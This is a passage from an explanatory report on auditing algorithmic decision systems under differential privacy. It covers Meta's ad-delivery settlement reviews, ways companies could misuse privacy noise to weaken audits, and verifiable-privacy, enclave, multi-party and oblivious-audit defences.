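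The same missing number makes the two synthetic tests hard to reconcile. Noise lowered coverage at the 5% threshold by 21 points in the first report and raised it by half a point in the fifth. Guidehouse built new synthetic data between the two reports. More impressions per ad in the new data would explain much of the change, and so would a larger ε.

### Blaming the noise

Imana and colleagues' main objection is that Meta could attribute any discrepancy to the noise. If Guidehouse ran its own test ads and got different numbers from Meta's, neither side could show whether the noise or a false report caused the difference.

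Whether Meta can plausibly blame privacy noise for a discrepancy in its reports depends on ε. Suppose Guidehouse placed a test ad and established that 150 of its 1,000 impressions went to Black users, but Meta's report said 200. Laplace noise is off by 50 or more with probability e^(−50ε). At ε = 1 that practically never happens, and at ε = 0.1 it happens 0.7% of the time, so noise would be an unlikely explanation. At ε = 0.01 it happens 61% of the time, so noise could easily account for the discrepancy. A reviewer who doesn't know ε can't test Meta's explanation and has to accept it.

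Even at ε = 0.01, noise is a plausible excuse only for a few ads at a time. Over 100 test ads of this size, the average error would have a standard deviation of about 14 impressions, so noise would very rarely produce an average difference of 50. Guidehouse's main obstacle was that it had no test ads to compare. Imana and colleagues also recommend that future settlements require Meta to certify its noise, as discussed in the next section.

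### Meta's reason for the noise

Meta does not store its users' race, whether stated or inferred. It estimates race only to calculate totals, using the surname-and-location method from the previous section with the same 50% cut-off. Guidehouse quotes Meta as saying the noise is there to prevent "adversarial disclosure or re-identification by any party", and adds that Meta designed the process to avoid creating a lasting record of anyone's race. The settlement allowed for this and recorded Meta's proposal to use only aggregate figures, with protections against identifying individuals.

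This reason is serious, particularly for the counts inside the VRS. Meta's systems must record who saw each ad. If they also kept an exact count by race after every few impressions, someone with access to both could often work out which group a viewer had been assigned to. Repeating this across many ads with overlapping audiences could reveal the labels of many people and create the database of users' race that Meta had set out to avoid. The lender's developers in the previous section recovered labels from exact bias reports in much the same way.

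Imana and colleagues doubt that the threat is real. They quote Meta's academic paper on the VRS, which says that differential privacy will "address various common issues such as privacy attacks" and cites a general survey of such attacks. They object that the paper doesn't identify who might attack the data or how. The estimation method is also public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can produce the same estimate without Meta. Guidehouse, which received the data, presumably worked under a strict contract that forbade re-identification.

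These objections are strong against the noise in the reviewer's data. Guidehouse got scrambled ad IDs and totals, without lists of who had seen which ads, and the settlement let Meta bind it to confidentiality. The settlement also required Guidehouse to pass its information to the Justice Department on request, and users might reasonably not want the government to be able to infer their race from Meta's data. But that concern supports limiting what Guidehouse passes on more than it supports hiding exact counts from Guidehouse. The objections are weaker against the noise inside the VRS, where whoever looks at the counts may also have the list of viewers. None of this is a reason to keep ε secret, since differential privacy holds even when everyone knows the parameters.

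### Problems that exact data would not fix

Much of Imana and colleagues' criticism is unrelated to noise. For example, variance is based on impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has zero variance by sex if the eligible audience is half men and half women.

Coverage also gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could meet the targets on small ads and leave the largest ones uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 81.0% target for race lets 19% of ads miss the threshold, and the largest 19% of the political ads accounted for 79% of impressions. The researchers did not find that Meta leaves its largest ads uncorrected, and political ads may differ from housing ads,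 but a reviewer could check for this with the data Guidehouse already had.

The method of estimating race affected the results more than the noise did. In the fifth report's synthetic data, Guidehouse tested raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 60%. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, and with no noise in either calculation, this change lowered coverage by 1.3 points at the 5% threshold and raised it by 2.5 points at the 10% threshold.

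Sampling also adds ordinary random error. Meta measures each eligible audience from a daily sample of about 6,000 users, giving a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points for a share near 50%. Guidehouse treated any sample above 385 users as large enough because that keeps the margin within five points. That is a generous allowance, since the stricter threshold is itself 5%. Few ads had samples that small, and Meta still met its targets when Guidehouse counted all those ads as failures.

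Some errors were procedural. In its fourth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024), Guidehouse reported that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. Including them did not change the verdict. Guidehouse found the omission despite the noise, though doing so took access and some persistence.

The best independent evidence on whether the VRS worked comes from ads that Imana and colleagues bought themselves. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as housing so that the VRS would apply. None was really a housing ad, because Meta forbids leaving those unlabelled. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with the VRS.

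The comparison is a little circular, because they estimated the eligible shares from the average delivery of the VRS ads. But those estimates, such as 42% Black and 58% White, closely match the 43% and 57% they got separately from audience sizes.

In the same experiment, ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The compliance reports could not have shown this because Guidehouse received no data on prices. In several tests of a hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad. Running a separate campaign for each group, with the budget split equally, reached more people in every group than the VRS did.

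Imana and colleagues also tested job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to these ads, without public targets. The hair-product ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when they labelled it as housing, but 55% to 60% Black when they labelled it as employment or credit, which was close to the result without the VRS.

### The end of the settlement

The settlement allowed Guidehouse to request more information than its reports suggest it did. Meta had to provide whatever information was necessary to verify compliance, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* confirms that the court had the final say in any dispute over that information. If Guidehouse had thought the noise made verification impossible, it could have asked for exact counts. Instead, it accepted the noise as part of the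 agreed metrics.

Meta had to report only during the settlement, which was due to end on June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The page dates from January 2025, so it doesn't show what later reviews found or whether the settlement ended on schedule.

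## Who controls the noise, and how honest noise can be proved

A lender that answered every question about its approvals with "550" would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, because changing one applicant's record would never change the answer. Differential privacy only limits how much a release may reveal, so a company that promises ε = 1 and then adds enough noise for ε = 0.01 has kept its promise. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* that audit rules that allow any mechanism meeting a privacy limit also allow a constant answer.

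The extra noise can ruin an audit. With 397 applicants per group and Laplace noise at ε = 1, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in approval rates. If the noise is actually set at ε = 0.01, that chance falls to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, because the measured gap would have to exceed 100 percentage points to rule out chance. An auditor who didn't know about the extra noise and used the error bars for ε = 1 would wrongly accuse about 86% of the lenders that have no gap.

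The lender can reach the same noise level by overstating the sensitivity instead of lowering ε. The scale of Laplace noise is the sensitivity (the most that one applicant can change the result) divided by ε. One applicant can change the number of approvals by only one, but if the lender declares a sensitivity of 100, the noise at ε = 1 has a scale of 100 people. The advertised ε is still a true upper bound on the privacy loss, so an auditor needs to know the scale of the noise as well as ε.

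### Signs that noise is a pretext

An auditor can check whether the noise fits the reason the company gives for it, though no measurement can establish the company's motive. A company with a genuine reason should be able to state a threat model: who might misuse the exact figures, what else that person knows, and what they could learn about whom. The auditor can test some of this. If the lender says that anyone who sees exact approval counts could identify applicants, it should also add noise when it gives the same counts to investors. If investors get exact figures, the stated threat is probably not the reason for the noise.

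How the company spends its privacy budget is also informative. A lender might use up the budget on weekly marketing reports and then tell the auditor nothing is left. The limit would be real, but the lender would have chosen to restrict the auditor rather than its own marketing.

Disclosure is easier to judge. Since differential privacy doesn't depend on secrecy, a company can publish its mechanism, noise scale and ε without giving up any privacy. A company that keeps ε secret, as Meta did in public, needs some other justification. (Some rival privacy frameworks do require secret noise settings, and one of them comes up below.)

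The most useful commitment is a minimum accuracy, because the privacy guarantee doesn't set one. The lender could promise that each published count will be within three people of the truth 95% of the time, which Laplace noise at ε = 1 achieves. It would be better to promise a result that matters to the audit, such as an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap at the actual group sizes. A constant answer fails any such standard. If the lender's privacy needs rule out that much accuracy, it can say so before the audit starts, and the regulator can look for other evidence.

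None of these signs is conclusive. A company may leave out a threat model through carelessness, or dishonestly write a plausible one for noise it wants for other reasons. I would put the most weight on the accuracy commitment, since it limits the damage whatever the company's motive.

### When the developer knows where the audit is weak

Noise can weaken an audit even if the developer never tampers with the noise. When an audit measures some harms more precisely than others, a developer who knows this can fix the problems the auditor will see and neglect the rest. Burnat and Davidson model this as a game in which the auditor moves first.

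In their running example, a regulator audits a screening model for excess false positives in several subgroups. The auditor has a total ε to divide among the statistics and a limited capacity to investigate suspicious results. They announce both divisions, and the developer then decides how much effort m to spend on repairing each problem. The *observability* of a statistic is

η = π(1 − e^(−ε))

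where π is its share of the investigating capacity. The expression in brackets stands for how informative the noisy statistic is. It represents a test's power above the false-alarm rate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose each harm starts at 1, effort m reduces it to e^(−m), and the effort costs m²/2. The developer wants to minimize its exposure to the audit plus the cost of repairs, so it adds effort until the next bit of effort costs as much as it saves in exposure. This happens when η·e^(−m) = m. The auditor cares about harm that remains and is hard to observe. Their score, which Burnat and Davidson call the *observability gap*, is

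Σ w(1 − η)e^(−m)

where w is the social importance of each harm. A lower score is better.

In the worked example there are three subgroups, with importance 3, 1 and 1, and a total ε of 3. The auditor can treat them equally or concentrate on the first:

| | Equal split, every group | Unequal split, group 1 | Unequal split, groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of investigating capacity | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
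| ε | 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Observability | 0.211 | 0.546 | 0.052 |
| Developer's repair effort | 0.177 | 0.375 | 0.049 |
| Remaining harm | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.952 |

With the equal split, the gap is 5 × 0.789 × 0.838, or 3.308 using unrounded factors. With the unequal split, it is 3 × 0.454 × 0.687 for the first group plus 2 × 0.948 × 0.952 for the others, or 2.742. The gap is 17% lower even though the developer has nearly stopped fixing the problems of groups 2 and 3.

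The 17% overstates how much the unequal split helps the people affected. Remaining harm weighted by importance falls by only 5%, from 4.19 to 3.97, and unweighted harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. If the developer had left its repairs unchanged after the auditor switched, the gap would have been 2.73, so the score improves because the auditor watches the first group more closely, rather than because the repairs got better. Whether the switch is a good idea depends on whether the first group's harm really matters three times as much.

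Burnat and Davidson also prove that uneven observation can widen the gap. They consider two equal harms and a developer that spends its whole repair budget. Because repairs have diminishing returns, moving effort from the less visible harm to the more visible one adds more harm than it removes. The gap is then larger than under an equal split, provided the less visible harm counts at least as much as the other in the auditor's score. With other weights, the developer's reaction can reduce the gap.

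Dividing the privacy budget in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best either. In one counterexample, two harms are equally large, but as ε rises, the statistic for one becomes informative twice as fast as the statistic for the other. A proportional split gives each statistic ε = 1, at which the faster one scores 0.86 out of 1 for informativeness and the slower one 0.63. Extra ε would improve the slower one more, so the auditor should move some of the budget to it.

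They then wrote an algorithm that searches for a good division while accounting for the developer's likely response, and tested it on simulated audits. Compared with an equal split, it lowered the gap by 5% to 14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20% to 44% when they didn't. Compared with dividing everything by importance, which is a fairer baseline, it lowered the gap by 13% to 20%. At the tightest privacy budget, a total ε of 0.1, all the methods did about equally well.

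These results show that the algorithm works within the model. Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond this way. The model also simplifies how informative a statistic is by fixing the size of the harm at a reference level, although larger harms are easier to detect. In the simulations, the actual harm often differed a lot from that level.

The most important assumption here is that the developer cannot alter the noise. A regulator or trusted service runs the mechanism or can enforce it, and the developer controls only its repairs. If the developer in the three-group example could send constant answers instead, observability would be zero for every group, the developer would have no reason to repair anything, and the gap would rise to 5.

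The auditor can also keep secret which results it will investigate, although a developer that adds the noise itself will still know which statistics are noisiest. The game assumes that the auditor announces its choices in advance, so it does not measure how much secrecy would help.

### Noise-aware inference from a published mechanism

If the company publishes how it adds the noise, the auditor can treat it as another source of error of known size. The auditor first corrects for any systematic distortion and then widens the error bars.

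Laplace noise averages zero, so it does not bias a count. The lender's table shows 602 and 499 approvals among 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 10.3 percentage points. Sampling error gives that gap a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and noise at ε = 0.1 would contribute another 2.0. Because variances add, the combined standard deviation would be 3.0 points and the 95% interval would run from 4.5 to 16.1 points. An auditor who ignored the noise would get an interval of 6.0 to 14.6 points. If the rules allow a gap of up to five points, that auditor would declare a violation even though the correct interval includes gaps that comply.

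Local noise does distort the result. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, describe the correction for RAPPOR, a mechanism that Google used to collect statistics from its users. Each person's answer is a row of zeros with a single one marking their category. RAPPOR flips every entry with probability

f = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2))

It uses ε/2 because the rows of two people in different categories differ in two places. If n people report and c of the reports have a one in some category, the estimate of the true number is

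(c − nf)/(1 − 2f)

At ε = 1, f is 0.378. Suppose 10,000 rejected applicants report the reason they were given, and 4,010 reports have a one for "insufficient income". The flips alone would produce about 3,775 ones. Subtracting these and dividing the remaining 235 by 0.245 gives an estimate of 960 people. The standard deviation is about 198, so the true number is probably between 570 and 1,350.

A wrong ε would do more damage here than a missing one. If the company had actually used ε = 0.5, the same 960 people would lead to about 4,500 ones. An auditor who applied the formula for ε = 1 would then estimate 2,950 people, with error bars that look normal. Rounding also matters in principle, because software has to approximate f with whole numbers. Sun and colleagues' estimates stay correct on average because they use the rounded probabilities that the software actually applies.

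All of this assumes that the lender drew the noise from the published distribution and released the first draw. The lender could instead draw the noise 20 times and release the table with the smallest gap. At ε = 0.1, this would typically shrink the gap by 3.7 points. The auditor couldn't detect this from the table, since noise of that size also occurs by chance.

### Verifiable differential privacy, step by step

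*Verifiable differential privacy* means that a release comes with a cryptographic proof that the company drew and added its noise as promised. The protocol in Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, works roughly like this when one lender reports to one auditor:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its records, as in the deletion proofs described earlier.
2. The lender picks a secret random number and commits to that as well.
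3. The auditor then picks a second random number and sends it to the lender. The sum of the two numbers, wrapped around at a fixed maximum, is the seed.
4. The lender feeds the seed into an agreed generator, which produces a long series of coin flips. It turns these into noise by an agreed recipe and adds the noise to the exact count.
5. The lender sends the noisy count with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the auditor that the committed records and the two random numbers lead to exactly this answer, and reveals nothing else about them.
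6. The auditor checks the proof. If it is valid, they analyse the count with noise-aware inference.

A one-digit example shows why both parties contribute to the seed. The lender commits to 7 and the auditor then picks 5, so the sum is 12 and the seed is its last digit, 2. The lender can't steer the result, because it committed to the 7 before it saw the 5. The auditor doesn't know the 7, so it can't work out the noise and subtract it. As long as one of them picks at random, every seed is equally likely.

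Replaying the noise from a shared seed, as described earlier for language models, would not keep it hidden in this way.

The recipe for the noise has to be simple, because the lender must prove every step of it. Sun and He use the *discrete Laplace* distribution, a version of Laplace noise that takes only whole numbers. They subtract one random number from another, where each number x has a probability proportional to e^(−εx) (for a count). If you write such a number in binary, its digits are independent of each other, and the digit worth 2^i is a one with probability

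1/(1 + e^(ε·2^i))

At ε = 1, these probabilities are 27%, 12%, 1.8% and 0.03% for the first four digits, so a few digits are nearly enough. To produce the first digit, the lender could read ten coin flips as a number from 0 to 1,023 and write a one if the number is below 275, which happens 26.9% of the time. Sun and He choose the precision of each digit's probability so that the final ε is within 5% of its target.

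The lender has to prove that it added noise by a specified procedure, so neither a constant answer nor a hundredfold increase in the noise will pass. This closes the loophole described at the start of this section. Proving only that a release "satisfies ε = 1" would leave it open, because a constant answer also satisfies that condition.

Sun and He designed their protocol for several servers that each hold part of the data. This creates another way to cheat, because two servers could add noise of r and −r. Each value would have the right distribution, but the two would cancel and expose the exact total. The verifier prevents this by sending every server its own random number, which makes their noise independent even if they conspire.

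### Redrawing and withholding answers

The order of the steps is essential. Sun and colleagues prove that if the server sends its random number first, and the other party can compute its own report before replying, that party can try new secret numbers until it gets an answer it likes. Every attempt comes with a valid proof. The extra commitment at the start prevents this by leaving only one answer that can pass.

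A party can still look at that one answer and decide not to send it. If a lender can claim that the system crashed whenever the noisy gap looks bad, and then start again, it regains most of the advantage of redrawing the noise. The simplest remedy is for the audit agreement to count a missing answer as a failed audit, or to require the lender to resume with the same committed numbers.

Such a rule doesn't work well when thousands of individuals send the reports, because some may drop out for innocent reasons. An auditor could face this problem when volunteers report the ads they saw and some of the accounts secretly belong to the platform. An earlier system, Vεrity, deals with this problem by encrypting the report so that the sender can't read it. But in the configuration its developers reported, which handled yes/no answers, the sender and the server each computed for more than 20 minutes.

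Sun and colleagues accept the dropouts and analyze how much harm they do. For RAPPOR and two more compact mechanisms, dishonest participants who can only withhold reports do less worst-case damage than those who can send anything. The damage is smaller by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of categories, which is roughly ten for 100 categories. There is no comparable gain for yes/no answers, so the lightweight proof helps a survey of rejection reasons more than a survey of approvals.

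### How recent systems compare

Researchers have built proofs for several kinds of noise, but they report the resources these proofs require in ways that are hard to compare. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) presents a system that proves a company computed a noisy median correctly. The noisy median is chosen by a lottery like the one for film recommendations, in which values near the true median are the most likely to win. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a different framework, PAC privacy, which limits an attacker's chance of guessing the private data or something close to it.

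| System | What it covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and He | Discrete Laplace noise on counts, from one server or several | Proving takes 1/50 to about 1/4,000,000 of the time that an older system needs |
| Kwon | A noisy median of values from 0 to 99 | At ε = 0.5, proving takes 18 seconds for 1,000 records and 259 seconds for 7,000; checking takes 0.02 to 0.28 seconds |
| Repetto and colleagues | Noise on clustering, on a simple classifier and on database statistics | Roughly proportional to the number of samples used to set the noise, measured in simulated processor cycles |
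| Sun and colleagues | Local noise on answers with many categories | Under half a second per participant, with modelled network delays |

The older system in the first row adds binomial noise, which is generated by counting heads in a series of coin flips. It took more than 30 minutes for a single number at ε = 0.001. The number of flips it needs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, while the number Sun and He's system needs grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε, so their advantage is largest when ε is small. The factor of four million is partly an extrapolation, because Sun and He estimated, rather than measured, any running time above about three hours. The smaller factors are more relevant at the values of ε that most audits would use.

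Proof size is unlikely to be an obstacle. Sun and He's proofs stay the same size however complicated the noise recipe is, and Repetto and colleagues report that proofs of the type Kwon uses are around 128 bytes. But in Kwon's system the verifier also has to compare one commitment for every record, so the amount to check still grows with the dataset. Kwon's type of proof also often needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the keys for making and checking proofs. An auditor should not let the audited company do this alone, because whoever keeps the secret numbers from the setup may be able to forge proofs. Repetto and colleagues chose a type that doesn't need a trusted setup.

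For an audit like the lender's, computing time is no longer a good reason to refuse a proof, because the release consists of a few counts over a few thousand records. Proofs about the training of a large model take much more computing time, as the deletion proofs described earlier show.

PAC privacy is less suitable for an auditor. The company determines the noise by running its algorithm on many random samples of the data and measuring how much the results vary. The noise settings therefore depend on private data, and Repetto and colleagues keep them secret and publish only a fingerprint of them. The auditor can verify that the company used the settings behind the fingerprint, but doesn't learn how large the noise was and so can't calculate error bars. A proof that the noise was below some stated size would be a natural and helpful addition.

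The paper's implementation also has the verifier supply the random numbers, which looks unsafe as the paper describes it. The noise is a fixed secret setting multiplied by a random number the verifier knows, so a verifier who asked the same question twice could solve two equations for the setting and the exact answer. Letting both parties contribute to the random seed would prevent this.

### What a proof leaves open

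A valid proof shows that the noisy answer follows from the committed data, but not that the data are true. If the lender changes 50 rejections to approvals before it commits to the table, it can carry out every later step honestly and the proof will be valid. Sun and He have participants prove that their data are valid, but this only means that the data have an allowed form. Such a check can reject a bank transaction dated 221 BC, which is one of their examples, but not an invented transaction with a plausible date.

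Kwon's design suggests a partial remedy. In it, the people who supply the data publish the commitments themselves, and the verifier compares these with the data the company used. If applicants committed to the decisions they received, the lender could not alter those decisions later. But Kwon assumes that everyone who supplies data is honest, and a lender could invent applicants.

The proof also doesn't show that the decisions in the table came from the model the lender uses for its customers. The lender could commit to genuine decisions by a model it retired last month, or run a fairer model on the applicants it knows are in the audit. To rule this out, it would have to commit to the deployed model and prove that this model made each decision. The next section discusses trusted hardware and joint computation, which offer other ways to link the table to the deployed model.

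The agreed algorithm may itself be wrong. Cebere, Erb and colleagues point out in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that zero-knowledge proofs only show that a company ran the algorithm it described. If the description understates how much one person's data can change the result, the company can prove that it followed the description and still protect people less than it claims.

Nor does a proof give the auditor any more statistical power. It reveals nothing beyond the noisy answer, and the answer has the same distribution as honest noise without a proof. At any given ε, the cap on deletion tests and the number of applicants needed to detect a gap therefore stay the same. (Strictly, the privacy guarantee now holds only against people with realistic computing power, since someone with unlimited power could break the cryptography.)

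A proof that the noise was drawn honestly lets the auditor rely on the published error bars. Without one, an auditor who suspects that the lender picked the best of 20 draws has to allow for another 3.7 points in the table from the previous example. An interval of 4.5 to 16.1 points would then reach nearly 20. The proof also means that nobody can blame a surprising result on noise of an unknown size.

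### Tests of privacy claims look for too little noise

The better-known way to check a company's noise is the statistical test described at the start of the report, in which a tester tries to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. Rearranging the cap on power gives the lower bound

ε ≥ ln((power − δ)/a)

If the tester achieves 40% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. (In practice, the tester also allows for uncertainty in both rates.) With 5% power at the same false-alarm rate, the lower bound is zero and the test does not refute the claim.

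A mechanism that always returns the same answer gets the best possible result on this privacy test, and so does any mechanism that adds a hundred times too much noise. That is appropriate for a test meant to protect the people in the data, but it means that passing the test is not evidence that a company's audit channel is trustworthy.

Tests for too little noise remain necessary, because mistakes are common. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations. Testing only the final output of a complicated program takes a huge number of runs and doesn't locate the fault, so they check the program's internal steps. They run the program on one dataset and record the output of each noisy step. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset and force every noisy step to return the recorded output. Anything that still differs after a noisy step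 must have leaked from the data by another route. They also measure how far apart the inputs to each noisy step are. If the declared sensitivity is 1 and the inputs differ by 5, the program adds too little noise.

The same measurement could reveal an inflated sensitivity, although the tool doesn't treat that as an error. A lender that declares a sensitivity of 100 for a count passes, because the measured difference of 1 is below 100. An auditor concerned about excess noise would want to know about that gap. The inflation is obvious for a count, but for more complicated statistics, a small measured difference may only mean that nobody has tried the worst pair of datasets.

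An auditor can test directly for too much noise if they know the true answer. They could give the company an invented table, have it run its mechanism 20 times, and average the sizes of the errors. At ε = 1, the average error on a count should be about one person, and the promised noise would produce an average above 1.4 only 5% of the time. If the noise were twice as large as promised, the auditor would have a 93% chance of noticing. Because the table is invented, the test doesn't use up anyone's privacy budget.

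The weakness, as with Guidehouse's synthetic ads, is that the company knows which data are invented. Even access to the code may not reveal deliberate cheating. In 2026, Sun and He reported a way to hide a backdoor in a privacy library. Whoever planted it can learn far more about individuals than the stated ε allows, but nobody else can feasibly distinguish the output from honest noise, even with statistical tests. A proof tied to the real data and to a jointly chosen seed could rule out such a backdoor, because the company would have to show how it produced that particular answer.

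## Giving auditors access without the noise

An auditor who could compute on a lender's exact records would have no noise to correct for. Several designs allow this without giving the auditor the records. They run the audit on exact data inside a protected setting and add noise only to the result that leaves it.

Adding noise to the result is still worthwhile, because exact results can expose individuals, as happened when exact bias reports revealed people's race. Adding it once to a total at ε = 1 barely raises the number of applicants the auditor needs. If the program releases only a verdict, it should add noise to the counts and then compare the resulting gap with the tolerance. Randomizing the verdict itself at ε = 1 would make it wrong 27% of the time, however many applicants the audit covered.

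Deletion requests are an exception. Whether a company still holds Alice's record is a fact about one person, so the cap on statistical power applies to any differentially private answer, even if the program producing it sees the whole database. Somebody has to look Alice up and report yes or no without added noise, which is fine if Alice asked for the check.

### Secure facilities

The simplest protected setting is a secure facility. A researcher applies for access, passes vetting and analyses the records on the facility's own computers. Staff check each table before it leaves. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, point to the US Census Bureau's research data centers, which support hundreds of projects a year at 37 locations. They estimate that a similar facility for social media data would cost $2–5 million to set up.

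The auditor can examine single cases and follow up on anything odd, which a noisy table doesn't allow. Burnat and Davidson rate differential privacy as weak for studying content moderation, where a researcher needs to see which posts a platform removed and why. They guess that secure facilities could support 90–95% of the research that was possible before platforms restricted access, and that a differentially private query service could handle 75–85% of questions about totals. (These percentages come from their own list of research questions, and nobody has tested them.)

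This arrangement relies on the researchers to keep what they see confidential and on the company to supply true and complete data. Even small omissions can distort an audit. *Access Denied* simulated an audit of a model that predicts who has public health insurance. When the auditor ran the model on records missing only the two or three least important fields, the estimated racial gaps became unreliable. When the true gap was large, the missing fields made it look smaller.

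Manual checks of the output can also miss a leak. Two projects might each publish a harmless-looking table, one covering 1,000 applicants and the other covering all but one of them. Subtracting one table from the other reveals the missing person's outcome. Adding noise to everything that leaves the room and keeping a running total of the privacy loss limits this leak, even if no reviewer compares the tables.

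### Hardware enclaves

A *hardware enclave* replaces the guarded room with a protected area inside a computer chip. The chip is designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading the data there. An audit could work as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a program that computes approval rates and adds noise to them. Both keep a fingerprint of its code.
2. The company loads the program into an enclave. The chip measures the code and signs a statement of the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is *attestation*.
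3. The auditor checks the signature and the fingerprint.
4. The company encrypts its records so that only that program can read them. The program runs and releases the noisy rates.

The auditor learns only the rates and knows which code produced them. An enclave runs the program as ordinary code, so it avoids most of the computing time that cryptographic proofs need.

Attestation can also link an audit to the deployed model, which a proof about the noise can't do. If the lender serves its customers from an enclave too, the auditor can check that the model there has the same fingerprint as the model that passed the audit.

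The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing or by tampering with the hardware, and a company that runs the audit on its own machines has full physical access to them. Having a neutral party host the audit would reduce this risk. Attestation also covers only the code, so it can't show that the data are true, and neither can a proof about the noise.

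### Secure multi-party computation

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure wage gaps by sex and race across employers, none of which reveals its payroll. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad et al., 2026) describes a version for hiring. After applying for a job, a candidate can give a sensitive attribute x, such as their sex coded as 0 or 1, to a trusted third party. The third party picks a random number r, sends x + r to the employer and keeps x − r. Each number looks random, but their average is x.

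Suppose the employer hired three people with attributes 1, 0 and 1, and the random numbers were 37, 12 and 5. The employer holds 38, 12 and 6, which add up to 56. The third party holds −36, −12 and −4, which add up to −52. They exchange only these totals, and half of 56 − 52 is 2, the number of people hired from the group coded 1. Doing the same for all applicants gives the hiring rates, with no noise. (A real system would make the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, since an unusually large share would otherwise hint at x.)

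In the scheme He and colleagues describe, the third party sees x when splitting it, so the candidate has to trust the third party not to keep a copy. Splitting x on the candidate's own device would avoid this. If the employer and the third party pool their numbers, they can recover everyone's attribute. They can also learn one person's attribute without breaking the protocol, by computing totals for two sets of applicants that differ only in that person. MPC hides the inputs but doesn't limit what the output reveals, so adding noise to the totals is still useful.

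Additions like these take little computing, but running a large model inside MPC would take far more. For a hiring audit, getting people to take part is probably harder. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in Europe what mattered to them. Asked directly, they ranked the type of information and the privacy protection as most important, but when they chose between concrete scenarios, the purpose of the audit and the payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies. These choices were hypothetical, and real volunteers may differ from the rest of their group, as in the job-ad audit. Exact arithmetic can't correct for that difference.

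Candidates who provide data can also report the decisions they received. If the protocol uses those reports, the employer can't substitute decisions from a fairer model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A company can also prove that its model meets a fairness rule without revealing anything else. It publishes a commitment to the model, the parties fix a set of test records, and the company proves that the committed model's approval rates on those records differ by at most the tolerance. The auditor learns that the model passed but doesn't see the model, the individual decisions or the size of the gap. The proof adds no noise that could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

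*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites several such systems, including one that proves a company trained a decision tree fairly. The paper warns that these systems need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. The amount depends on what the company proves. Training made the deletion proofs described earlier so slow, but running a finished model on some test records takes much less work.

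The proof covers only the test records, so a lender that can choose them could pick people whom its model happens to treat equally. A system from 2025 addresses this by proving fairness on the data the company receives in deployment. The auditor still has to make sure that the company includes every customer, for example by letting customers check that their own decisions are in the proof.

### Hiding which answers the auditor checks

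These designs all protect the company's data from the auditor, while an *oblivious audit* hides the auditor's questions from the company. The 2026 paper that proposes it illustrates the need with a 2025 Reuters report on Japanese regulators, who were using keyword searches in Meta's public ad library to look for scam ads. Meta tracked the keywords, ran the same searches and deleted the ads, so the regulators saw fewer scam ads than users did.

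The protocol, R²esPIR, uses *private information retrieval* (PIR), which lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one. Suppose the provider holds the answers 1, 0, 0, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends an encrypted list, 0, 0, 1, 0. The encryption allows arithmetic on the hidden numbers, so the provider can multiply each one by the matching answer and add up the results without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the sum and gets the third answer, 0. The audit then has four steps:

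1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large *candidate set* of cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset, the *audit set*, fetches its answers through PIR and calculates the gap between groups.
4. The auditor also compares a few answers, called *canaries*, with answers obtained elsewhere, for instance through the provider's public service. A mismatch exposes manipulation.

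PIR adds very little overhead. With a 128-kilobyte database, enough for about a million yes/no answers, a query takes about a millisecond and transfers eight kilobytes. With an eight-gigabyte database, it takes 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial preparation. According to the paper, the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in the audit set. However, standard PIR hides only the auditor's question, so a provider that wants to keep its other answers secret needs a variant that also protects the database.

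Manipulating an ordinary audit takes few changes. If d is the true gap, τ the tolerance and n the size of the smaller group in the audit set, a provider that knows the audit set has to change at least (d − τ)·n answers to pass. With 200 people in each group and one percentage point to hide, that is two answers. For the oblivious audit, the main theorem states that the provider can pass with probability at least 1 − β by changing

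(d − τ + √(2 ln(4/β)/n)) · N

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set and N is the size of its smaller group. The square root is a safety margin, since the provider doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw. With 1,000 people per group in the candidate set and β = 5%, the formula gives 220 answers.

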